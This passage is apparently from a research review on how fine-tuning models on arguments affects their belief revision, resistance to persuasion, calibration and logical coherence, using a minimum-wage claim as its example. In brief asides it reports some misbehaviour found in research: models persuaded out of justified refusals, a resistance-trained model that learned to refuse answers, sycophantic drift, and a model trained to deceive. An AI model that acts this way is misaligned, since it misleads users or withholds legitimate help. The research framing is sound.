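*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) tested 168 students on four health beliefs that hardly anyone questioned, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. The students read short defences of these beliefs and short attacks on them, then rated their agreement on a 15-point scale. A supportive defence gave two arguments for the belief. A refutational defence described two objections and answered them. The attack used either the same two objections or two new ones. The table shows average agreement when the defence came before the attack.

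| Defence | No attack | Attack with the answered objections | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Support | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutation | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Support alone produced the strongest agreement before any attack but gave little protection against one. Refutation protected the belief well against the objections it had answered, but not at all against new ones. Only support and refutation together helped against both kinds of objection. Some of the groups were small, which probably explains why students who had read a refutation agreed with the belief more after an attack than without one.

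The experiment that made this idea famous, also from 1961, left a few days between defence and attack. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated it in *Sixty Years Later* with 679 students at Dutch universities. After the attack, belief fell by 1.40 points among students who had read refutations, 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments, and 2.22 among those who had read neither. Refutation clearly protected belief better than support on both topics, but on one of them, the benefits of antibiotics, it did no better than no defence.

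McGuire proposed that a refutation makes the objection less plausible, and that the surprise of meeting an objection motivates people to look for more support. Fine-tuning could reproduce the first effect, since a model can learn what text follows an objection, but it is hard to see what would make a model look for more support. If that is right, a model trained on the reply about wage-setting power should do well against that objection and worse against a new one, such as that higher pay saves employers money by reducing staff turnover. A model trained only on supporting arguments should agree readily with the claim until someone objects, and then back down. A developer who compared data sets only by how often the trained model agrees with the claim would then wrongly choose the one with only supporting arguments.

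The difference between people and models is one reason for caution about this prediction. Another is that McGuire expected supporting arguments to work better for controversial beliefs, because people who know that others disagree with them take such arguments more seriously.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, discredited the evidence for a belief instead. Their students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, along with each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the other half. Some students then wrote an explanation of the pattern. Afterward, the researchers told most of them that the cases were fake and asked what they personally believed.

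For one measure, the students predicted how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option on five new problems. The table gives the prediction for successful firefighters minus the prediction for unsuccessful ones, in percentage points.

| | Risk-taker succeeded | Cautious man succeeded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still believed the cases were real | +42 | −39 | 81 |
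| Learned they were fake, after writing an explanation | +37 | −31 | 68 |
| Learned they were fake, wrote no explanation | +26 | −10 | 36 |

The gap should have disappeared once the students knew that the cases were fake, but more than four fifths of its original size remained among those who had explained the pattern, and less than half remained among the others. Each figure in the two middle columns averages only ten people, but the effect of explaining was statistically significant.

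Anderson and colleagues think people keep believing an explanation after its evidence is discredited because the explanation no longer depends on that evidence. A student who reads about two firefighters and comes up with a reason why brave ones would save more lives still finds it convincing after learning that both men were invented. The researchers accept that this can be reasonable, since thinking about fake cases may lead someone to notice a real cause. But the students who saw the opposite pattern explained it just as easily and held on to the opposite belief.

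This also predicts a drawback of training on arguments, which is that a model that has learned to explain a claim will keep the claim after losing the evidence for it. Anderson and New, in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, suggest that a person's belief may depend on how readily causal arguments for each side come to mind. That resembles the calculation in the first section, where a model that brought up labour costs more often also said yes more often. Discrediting one study of job losses would not make the labour-cost argument less available. The parallel is loose, since the students made up their own explanations, while a fine-tuned model learns explanations that someone else wrote.

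McGuire counted a belief that survived a challenge as a success, while Anderson and colleagues counted it as an error. A robustness score would be high in both cases. If training on arguments makes a model more robust, the model may have learned good replies, or its position may no longer depend on the evidence. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking people to explain the opposite result as well. The equivalent for a model would be training on texts that give the best explanation for each side.

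### How far arguments move models

In experiments so far, arguments in the prompt change models' positions substantially, but it is rarely clear whether the models should have changed them. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) gave nine models human-written arguments on disputed American issues, using 107 issues for five of the models and the ten most divisive for the other four. Without arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers were evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It always said yes after reading only arguments in favour, and said no 97% of the time after reading only arguments against.

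A single argument can outweigh several opposing ones. After reading only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative verdict on it. After reading three arguments against and one in favour, it gave a negative verdict 7% of the time. For eight of the nine models, a single dissenting argument shifted verdicts by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue. Some models also shifted against the arguments they read. Llama 3.1 8B supported a TikTok ban 12 percentage points more often after reading arguments against it.

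Triedman and Shmatikov say that their open-mindedness score has no right value, because the issues have no right answers. The score is also a flawed measure of good revision because it counts a shift only when the model's most common answer flips, so a fall from 95% to 55% support does not raise the score. It also gives the most weight to flips that follow equal numbers of arguments for and against, although an even balance is a weak reason to change sides.

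How the user presents the arguments can matter as much as what they contain. On Cisneros-Velarde's 30 questions, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answered yes to 13% without arguments. That figure rose to 60% when the prompt listed one-sentence arguments for yes in a paragraph, but only to 17% when it presented the same sentences as a dialogue in which the model had already said yes to each. When the model had to answer "I agree" or "I disagree" instead, the dialogue was more effective than the paragraph. Varying the number of arguments from three to seven made no consistent difference. A model weighing the arguments should have responded more to their number and less to their layout.

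Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied longer exposure. They asked models about moral dilemmas and safety queries, had them talk with another model for up to ten rounds, then asked again. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after a debate and up to 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% after a debate and up to 29.3% after persuasion. In another test, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% after doing its own research on the web.

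These models are now a generation old, but their results by persuasion technique are useful for judging any such figure. Of the five techniques the persuading model used, giving information was the most effective on GPT-5 (72.7%), compared with 65.7% for appeals to empathy and 64.4% for appeals to the views of prominent people. If GPT-5 had responded mainly to evidence, the gap should have been much larger. On gpt-oss-120b, all five techniques were about equally effective. In each pair, one model would answer the safety queries and the other would refuse, so some of the shifts may have been models giving up a justified refusal.

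The models' actions also changed, though not in step with their stated positions. When Geng and colleagues gave them tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position, GPT-5 changed its choice 40.6% of the time after a debate. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions 40.0% of the time, more often than it changed its stated positions. In longer conversations, stated positions mostly shifted in the early rounds, while actions kept changing. A test that stops after the model has restated its view could therefore miss part of the effect.

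Some recent work tries to separate good revision from bad. *BeliefShift* (2026) distinguishes belief changes caused by new evidence from sycophantic drift, which happens without any new information. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models findings for and against scientific hypotheses, such as that a drug makes a gene more active. On average, every model raised its belief in a hypothesis after supporting evidence and lowered it after refuting evidence, and most gave little weight to inconclusive results. The models agreed less on the size of the updates, which differed substantially even when they saw the same evidence.

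### Training models to resist and to yield

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, made an early attempt to train models both to hold a position and to revise it when they should. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn, some stubborn and some agreeable. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it led to later in the conversation. They trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of cases where the model should resist and where it should give in. For comparison, they trained other copies on only one kind of case.

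The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B. The first two columns come from a test in which half the challenges were correct. The last column comes from a separate data set in which an adversary argued only for false answers.

| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Adopted misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 85.8% |
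| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 15.1% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 22.7% |

The model trained only to resist rejected most corrections, and on the mixed test it was no better than the original at keeping right answers, although it has the best result in the last column. In another test, each answer got the reply "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The original model's accuracy dropped from 73.1% to 40.1%. The resisting model's accuracy barely changed, from 43.9% to 43.5%, but in some training runs it had learned to refuse to answer. The model trained on both kinds of case stayed at about 73%.

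On a contested claim, the developer's chosen position would have to stand in for the correct answer. Training would then reward the model for accepting arguments that favour that position and rejecting all others, however good they were. This would make the model partisan, even though the data would still contain equal numbers of arguments to accept and to reject.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could also predict with 96% accuracy whether their trained 8B model would change its answer, almost entirely from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference, and the researchers did not measure the quality of the arguments. Comparing answers by plausibility works for trivia because plausible answers tend to be correct. But fine-tuning on a position makes it more plausible to the model, so a model that compares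 answers this way would defend whatever position its developer had trained into it.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested only whether models hold their position. They asked six models yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and whether a post was hateful, then argued for the wrong answer over four turns. GPT-4o-mini kept 84% of its answers on general facts, and Llama 3.2 3B kept 4%. Larger models did not always resist better, since Qwen 2.5 7B resisted better on average than the 72B version. Hate speech is the closest of these topics to a contested one, but the researchers kept only questions on which GPT-4o was at least 95% sure of its answer.

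To address this, they fine-tuned each model on 400 of the conversations in which it had given in, training it to identify the rhetorical tactic and keep its answer. They also tried a system prompt that told the model to keep correct answers when someone argued against them. The table shows the share of answers that three of the models kept.

| Model | No remedy | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
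| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |

Fine-tuning added little to what the prompt achieved, and for Llama it did much worse than the prompt. The training method may explain part of the difference between models, because the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the others with a form of LoRA.

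The larger limitation is that every argument in the test supported a wrong answer, so the 98.6% score doesn't distinguish a careful model from one that never changes its answer. Training on these replies could easily produce the second kind, because a model can identify a tactic without answering the argument. If a user cited sound statistics about wages, for example, the model might call them an appeal to statistics and repeat its answer. Huang and colleagues could check for this by adding conversations in which the model starts with the wrong answer and the user is right, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did.

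### A premise-refutation test

A model that holds a claim for a reason should become less confident when it loses the reason. In *DeltaLogic*, the closest existing test, Dhanda (2026) gave small models logic puzzles, changed one premise and asked for the conclusion again. Some changes added support, some removed it, some added a fact that defeated the conclusion, and some were irrelevant. The irrelevant changes catch models that revise their answer whenever anything changes, so the design tests whether a model holds its position when it should, as well as whether it revises when it should.

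Qwen3-1.7B always revised correctly when a change added support for the conclusion, and never when a change removed support or defeated the conclusion. Qwen3-4B never revised correctly when support was removed, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini did so in two thirds of cases. These failures resemble the firefighter result, but each model was tested on only 20 or 30 puzzles. The prompt also contained all the premises, whereas a fine-tuned model's premises are stored in its weights. No published study appears to have refuted a premise taught by fine-tuning and then checked whether the model holds the conclusion less strongly.

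Researchers could do this with two copies of one model and two arguments for the minimum-wage claim. Copy A learns the labour-cost argument. Copy B learns that higher pay attracts better-qualified applicants, who then take the jobs of the least qualified. Both sets of training texts state the same conclusion equally often and match in length, tone and format. The researchers then show each copy a refutation of the labour-cost argument (a) and, in a separate conversation, a refutation of the applicant argument (b). If d is the fall in the probability of "yes", the effect of the trained reasons is:

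$$\big[d(A,a) - d(A,b)\big] - \big[d(B,a) - d(B,b)\big]$$

Suppose copy A's confidence falls by 30 points after the labour-cost refutation and 10 after the other, while copy B's falls by 15 and 25. Subtracting the second fall from the first gives 20 for A and −10 for B. The difference between these is 30 points, so each copy's confidence depends on the argument it learned. If the learned arguments had no effect on confidence, the difference would be about zero. The subtractions cancel out any difference in how strong the refutations are and in how easily the copies are persuaded in general.

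The refutations have to be good, which is difficult when economists dispute the premise. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a county and stipulating its facts. Suppose an audit there finds that the lowest-paid workers bring in $21 an hour and earn $12, and the question is whether an $18 minimum wage would reduce employment. The labour-cost argument then fails, and so does the rehearsed reply that a large rise would push wages above what the work is worth. A model that still gives this reply has learned to hold its position even against a good argument. If the researchers change the proposed minimum to $25, the labour-cost argument applies again and the model's confidence should recover.

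The test also needs bad arguments, to check that the model doesn't yield to every objection. A user could assert without evidence that the premise is false, or cite an audit of the county's bus routes. Neither should change the model's position much.

The researchers should measure the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" instead of asking the model to state it. Huang and colleagues found that asking for a confidence score made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and data set. The researchers should also test answers with and without written reasoning.

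A copy trained on the conclusion alone, with the same number of statements of the claim, would make the results easier to interpret. This copy might also lose confidence after the audit, because it had already learned the labour-cost argument in pretraining. If it loses as much confidence as copy A, the reasons in copy A's training did not make the position more dependent on that premise. If it loses more, training on arguments has made the model less responsive to counterevidence, as the firefighter experiments would predict.

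## Confidence on questions without an agreed answer

A model that becomes less confident when given good objections may still have started out far too confident. A developer who trains a model to answer "yes" to a question about the minimum wage also affects how confident the model is in that answer, often without deciding how confident it should be.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual example of a model that is correct on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. The Brier score grades each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The score averages these over all forecasts, and lower is better.

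Suppose the evidence gives the job-loss claim a 60% chance of being true, and the truth will one day come out. A model trained to say 95% and a model that says 60% can expect these scores:

$$0.6\,(1-0.95)^2 + 0.4\,(0-0.95)^2 = 0.3625$$

$$0.6\,(1-0.60)^2 + 0.4\,(0-0.60)^2 = 0.24$$

Always answering 50% scores 0.25, as noted in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026). The 95% model therefore does worse than this strategy, which requires no knowledge of labour markets, even though the model's answer is on the correct side of 50%. For any stated probability q, the expected score here is 0.24 + (q − 0.6)², so an honest 60% gets the best expected score. A scoring rule is called proper if no answer has a better expected score than the honest one.

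The calculation requires an outcome and a figure for how much confidence the evidence supports, and a contested claim has neither. For the claim that low pay is unjust, it isn't even clear what would count as an outcome.

### Substitutes for an answer key

One option is to turn the claim into a forecast, such as whether a county's restaurants will employ fewer people two years after it raises its minimum wage from $12 to $20. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains forecasting agents on questions that have already resolved, with the negative Brier score as the main reward. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), every model trained with a reward of this kind had a better Brier score than the original model on 965 unseen questions. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that resolved questions may also appear in the pretraining data, in which case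 the model could be remembering the answer. A worse problem in the minimum wage example is that the forecast is about employment, while the claim is about the wage rise's effect on employment. Restaurant jobs can disappear because a factory closed, or grow in a boom even though the wage rise eliminated some. A model could therefore be perfectly calibrated about county employment and still be badly wrong about how wage rises affect it.

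Testing a model on disputes that have since been settled avoids the wait for an answer. Geologists argued about continental drift for decades before most of them accepted it, so one could show a model the arguments as they stood in 1930 and score its confidence. But today's models are trained on text that reveals how the dispute ended. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) trains a model on historical text and uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to check whether later knowledge has leaked in. Even without leaks, settled disputes are a biased sample, because they are the ones for which decisive evidence turned up. Training a model's confidence on them might lead it to treat the minimum-wage dispute as just as decidable.

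Expert opinion is available straight away. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, used 8,094 statements from the UN climate panel's reports, each of which scientists had labelled with a confidence level. Models had to choose the hidden label from four options. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 48.7% of the time and people without climate expertise 36.2%. Most models were overconfident, especially about statements that the scientists had labelled low or medium. With web search, Gemini's accuracy rose to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues credit this to better evidence, but the reports are public and print each label right after the statement, so the search may have found the labels themselves.

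The panel's labels combine the strength of the evidence with the level of agreement among experts, but the two can differ. If 100 economists all think a claim is 60% likely and each is asked for a yes or no, all 100 will say yes, so agreement is 100% even though they all put the probability at 60%. If instead 60 economists say yes because they trust one data set and 40 say no because they trust another, the split measures how many economists trust each data set, not the probability that the claim is true.

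*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) finds that uncertainty about inflation on Kalshi, a prediction market, rises and falls with disagreement among professional forecasters. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable warning against high confidence, but it doesn't show exactly how confident to be.

Treating the majority view as the right answer also makes calibration harder to measure. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) graded small models against the majority verdict of human raters. Claude Haiku's calibration error was 0.051 where the raters were unanimous and 0.209 where they split two to one. Some of the extra error probably comes from the answer key, since the majority verdict is less reliable when raters disagree.

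Peer prediction, which needs no answer key, scores an answer by how well it helps to predict other models' answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), training on this signal restored most of the accuracy that a model had lost when researchers trained it to deceive. The researchers could show this only because they had correct answers to check against. On political questions, models that picked up the same lean from the web might well confirm each other's mistakes.

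### Rationales and calibration on 18 tasks

Zhu and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of calibration with and without reasons in the training data. They used 18 data sets covering mathematics, common sense, sentiment and topic classification, paraphrase, inference between sentences, word meanings and pronouns. GPT-3.5 wrote rationales for 20,000 training examples from each data set, and the researchers kept only those that ended in the correct answer. They then trained Llama 2 7B with and without these rationales, using the same settings.

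At test time, each model answered every question ten times. The researchers took the most common answer as the model's answer, and the share of samples that gave it as the model's confidence. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

Training on answers alone made calibration much worse than in the untrained model. Adding rationales reduced that damage on 12 of the 18 tasks, and on three the model was slightly better calibrated than before any training. Rationales also lowered accuracy on 11 tasks, so on at least five tasks they made the model both less accurate and better calibrated.

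Across tasks, the two effects were almost perfectly correlated (0.97):

$$\text{fall in calibration error} = 0.75 \times \text{gain in accuracy} + 0.046$$

On this line, rationales improve calibration unless they cost more than about six points of accuracy. Three of the data sets show the range:

| Data set | Change in accuracy | Change in calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +50.9 points | −0.544 |
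| CR (sentiment of product reviews) | −0.2 | −0.003 |
| QQP (whether two questions mean the same) | −9.2 | +0.032 |

Some of this correlation follows from how calibration error is calculated. A model that is always 90% confident and right 30% of the time has a calibration error of 0.60. If its accuracy rises to 80%, the error drops to 0.10 without any change in its confidence. The large calibration gains in mathematics may therefore reflect higher accuracy more than better estimates of confidence.

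Zhu and colleagues attribute both effects to task difficulty. Rationales helped most on tasks where the model trained on answers alone did badly, though those tasks also leave the most room for improvement. Rationales also helped more on tasks where Llama 2 wrote longer ones, but the length of GPT-3.5's rationales did not predict how much they helped.

To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the rationales on three tasks with meaningless placeholder tokens of about the same length. Accuracy returned to roughly the level reached by training on answers alone, so the harm came from the rationales' content, not their added length. In 100 cases where only the model trained with rationales was wrong, 57 rationales were illogical, 18 missed the point and 23 restated the question. The pattern of gains and losses held for three other models, for two stronger rationale writers and across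 a search over training settings.

They suggest that rationales protect calibration by spreading the loss over many tokens, which leaves less pressure on the last few. When a model trains on the bare answer, it can keep lowering the loss after it gets the answer right by becoming more confident in it. Their explanation fits the calculation in the first section, where the push on "yes" was twelve times weaker after good reasons.

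Training on arguments might not keep a model modest about the minimum wage. Zhu's tasks had different answers for different questions, while every rationale for a trained position ends in "yes". With or without rationales in its training data, such a model might answer "yes" in all ten samples, and its measured confidence would be 100%. The measure would also give 100% to a model that replied "probably yes, about 60%" ten times. When a question has several good answers, the measure understates confidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that models look unsure on such questions because they alternate among the answers.

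Asking the model to state its confidence as a number is no safer, and it can make models easier to persuade, as the previous section mentioned. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions that stated confidence may be learned rhetoric. A model trained on newspaper columns could learn to imitate the columnists' certainty as well as their prose.

### Rewarding honest confidence

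Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after its answer, and used this reward:

$$\text{reward} = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, stating 95% confidence earns 0.6 − 0.3625 = 0.2375 on average, and stating 60% earns 0.36.

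With the Brier term, the model's best strategy is to give the likeliest answer and state its true probability of being correct. If that probability is p, the answer scores p² on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores exactly zero. Not every proper scoring rule has this advantage. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, given with 60% confidence, would score −0.07 on average, which is worse than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer.

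Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining two passages, and removed one or both passages from many examples so that the answer would often be uncertain. Rewarding correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while the combined reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other data sets, the original model's calibration error of 0.40 rose to 0.46 with the correctness reward and fell to 0.21 with the combined reward, a much smaller improvement than on questions like those used in training.

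*RL-ARC* (2026) later refined the idea by also using the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) fine-tuned models so that their confidence before answering would rise and fall with the evidence they were given. This cut the Brier score by up to 60% on medical diagnosis and on questions that combine several facts. A model that reads a county's wage audit would ideally adjust its confidence in a similar way.

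All three methods require knowing which answers are correct. If a developer marks "yes" as correct every time, c is always 1, and the model gets the highest reward by saying "yes" with 100% confidence. The reward that corrected overconfidence on factual questions would therefore cause overconfidence here. The developer could instead train the model towards 60% confidence, with the kind of loss that Jo used to match public opinion, but someone would have to choose that figure.

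### Drift toward the starting opinion

One test of confidence doesn't require an answer key. A rational person can't expect to be more confident tomorrow, because she would then have reason to be more confident today. Suppose she is 60% sure of a claim and is about to read a study that has a two-in-three chance of raising her confidence to 70%. The other third of the time, the study has to lower it to 40%, so that the average stays at 60%.

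He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, checked whether models' reasoning has this property. They fitted a line through many questions:

$$\text{change in belief} = M \times \text{starting belief} + \text{constant}$$

M should be zero. If it is positive, high starting beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, whatever the question. The questions were forecasts, decisions on whether to accept academic papers, and opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and rated how strongly that step expressed the belief.

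When a model reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. M averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for forum opinions, so drift was greatest on the questions with no answer key. Asking the models to think critically barely lowered the average, from 0.075 with no instructions to 0.072. On the forecasts, greater drift was associated with worse Brier scores.

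These figures are for a single step of reasoning. Suppose a model with M = 0.1 stays at 50% when it starts there, and training has moved its belief about the minimum wage to 80%. Each step then increases the distance from 50% by a tenth, so after three steps the model is at 90% without having learned anything. Training on a position could in this way produce more confidence than the training texts express.

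The ratings are a weak point, since a judge may read the opening of an answer as tentative only because the model hasn't given its argument yet. A badly calibrated model can also pass the test. For example, a model that gives 95% confidence for every claim and never changes it shows no drift.

More reasoning doesn't reliably correct wrong answers or overconfidence. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that full written reasoning often reproduces a model's initial wrong answer, and Lacombe and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident. *DERELAB* (2026), however, found almost no confirmation bias when Qwen3-32B used extended thinking on one of its reasoning tasks, though it found the bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task.

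Exposing a model to opposing arguments may help more. He and colleagues also had each model debate a copy of itself. With debate, M on forecasts was negative in 12 of 18 cases and never distinguishable from zero. On the forum opinions, it was still positive in 17 of 18 cases, but only four of those results were statistically significant.

### One-sided arguments and arguments with objections

There are good theoretical reasons to think that one-sided arguments make a reader too sure. In the earlier example of 17 clues that are each right 60% of the time, three randomly drawn clues that all point to "yes" should raise a reader's confidence in "yes" from 50% to 77%. But an advocate for "yes" could nearly always find three such clues, even if the answer were "no", so clues the advocate picked should leave the reader at about 50%. A reader who forgets that an advocate chose them will be 77% sure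 on almost no evidence.

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) showed some people the arguments for only one side of a legal dispute and asked them to predict how many jurors, who saw both sides, would favour the plaintiff. Those people were more confident in their predictions than people who had seen both sides, and generally less accurate.

Models that argue for a side become more confident too. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, assigned ten models sides in 60 policy debates and had them privately bet on their chances of winning. Their average confidence rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% at the end, even though they had read their opponents' arguments. When models debated copies of themselves and knew that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence still rose from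 50% to 57%. The bets measured confidence in winning rather than confidence that the claim was true, and the experiment involved no training.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested a closer parallel to a trained position by giving AI judges a true or a false belief before they watched a debate. The debate lowered the judges' confidence, but they remained 4 to 13 points more confident in answers that fitted the belief they had been given. Judges given a false belief were more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one only 10% to 37% of the time.

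The case for including objections also starts with studies of people. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, found that people's confidence became more accurate when they wrote down a reason against the answer they had chosen. Writing down a reason in its favour didn't help. But listing opposing reasons doesn't always work. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers who listed reasons why they might miss their goals in a case were no better calibrated than other lawyers.

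The effect of an argued text on a model's confidence depends largely on how the text treats objections. The argued document from the first section raises the point about wage-setting power and promptly rejects it. A model trained on thousands of such documents could learn that objections to this claim always fail, and it might end up more confident than a model that never saw an objection. Balanced texts that leave an objection unrefuted are more likely to lower a model's confidence.

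No published study seems to have trained models on one-sided and two-sided arguments for the same contested claim and then compared their confidence. Even the evidence from prompts is thin. Cisneros-Velarde measured which side a model took and how often it stayed neutral, but not how confident it was. The share of yes-or-no questions on which gpt-oss-120b stayed neutral fell from 57% to 23% when the prompt listed one-sided arguments in a paragraph, but rose to 77% when it presented the same arguments as a dialogue.

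A developer who includes objections still has to decide how often they succeed. As in Jo's training on survey answers, the model would learn the proportion of "yes" and "no" answers in the texts. Its confidence would then reflect the developer's choice of texts and would match the evidence only if that choice did.

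## Agreement between a position, its reasons and its consequences

Measuring calibration requires known correct answers, but a tester can check whether a model's answers agree with one another on any claim, including contested ones. There are four kinds of agreement, and a model can have some without the others.

| What should agree | How a model trained on the minimum-wage claim could fail |
|---|---|
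| Answers to one question in different wordings | It says that a large rise would cost jobs, and also agrees that employment would hold up after a large rise |
| Premises and conclusion | It accepts every premise of the labour-cost argument but gives the conclusion even odds |
| Principle and conduct | It says that the state should not set prices, then drafts a rent cap when a city council asks for its recommendation |
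| Stated and operative reasons | It gives the labour-cost argument, but would have said yes whatever the argument said |

Comparing a model's answers reveals most of these failures. But if the reasons a model states differ from the ones that produce its answer, the difference can stay hidden until someone changes the stated reasons and checks whether the answer changes too.

### What two premises require of a conclusion

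Let A be the premise that a large rise in the minimum wage makes some low-paid work cost more than it brings in, and B the premise that employers cut any job that costs more than it brings in. Together they entail C, that a large rise would cost some low-paid jobs. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.8. C can be false only if A or B is false, and the chance of that is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. So:

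$$P(C) \ge P(A) + P(B) - 1 = 0.9 + 0.8 - 1 = 0.7$$

A model that puts C at 50% has made a mistake somewhere, and a tester can tell without knowing anything about labour markets. The bound sets no upper limit, because a wage rise could also cost jobs in some other way. It weakens quickly as arguments get longer. Five premises at 0.9 each guarantee only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.5, and ten guarantee nothing.

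Most policy arguments leave a premise unstated, and the bound doesn't apply until someone adds that premise. Suppose B says only that employers cut such jobs unless they can cover the cost by raising prices. The argument then needs a third premise, that they can't cover the cost this way. If the model gives this premise a probability of 0.5, the guaranteed minimum for the conclusion drops to 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 2 = 0.2. A model can therefore accept both stated premises, doubt the conclusion and still be consistent.

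### Learning the premises without the conclusion

Fine-tuning on claims A and B makes sentences that state them more probable. The loss has no term for C, a claim that follows from A and B, so any change in C's probability is a side effect. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) defines two properties that a model would need but that ordinary fine-tuning does not target. A model is coherent if the statements it assigns high probability are compatible, and complete if it also assigns high probability to everything they imply.

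The simplest test of completeness uses chains of two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including GPT-4o, invented facts such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in. For 450 of these chains, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, which gave the models practice in combining facts. On the other 243 chains, the models had learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they reasoned in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

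Models were better at combining two facts when both were in the same training document or in the prompt. It also helped if the model had learned one of the facts in pretraining. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly, though it recalled the invented facts over 99% of the time and the real ones about 65%.

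This mixed case is the closest to training on an argument, since a model already has many relevant premises from pretraining. But following a chain of facts is simpler than drawing a conclusion from general premises about employers, so the 20% figure may not apply to arguments. Models learn even the simpler task late. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models a prompt with three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked a question that required combining a birth year with a statement. Among models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, only the largest Transformers beat guessing, scoring about 50% where guessing would score 33%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

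Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, argues that fine-tuned models can reason well enough but that fine-tuning stores new facts in the wrong form. A model that has learned that a woman is now a citizen of Japan answers "Japan" when asked for her country, but often names her old country's head of state when asked for her country's head of state. To answer the second question correctly, the model has to represent her country as Japan in its middle layers, where it looks up the head of state, but fine-tuning mostly changes what it outputs at the end. Fine-tuned models answered about 30% of 213 such questions correctly, while the original models answered 51% to 54% of the same questions correctly under the original facts. Shi then added a loss term that makes the middle layers represent "her country" as they represent Japan, and accuracy rose to between 62% and 71%.

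That remedy requires an entity that the model has already learned about, such as Japan. It is unclear what the target would be for a premise about how much slack employers have.

### Adding inferences to the training data

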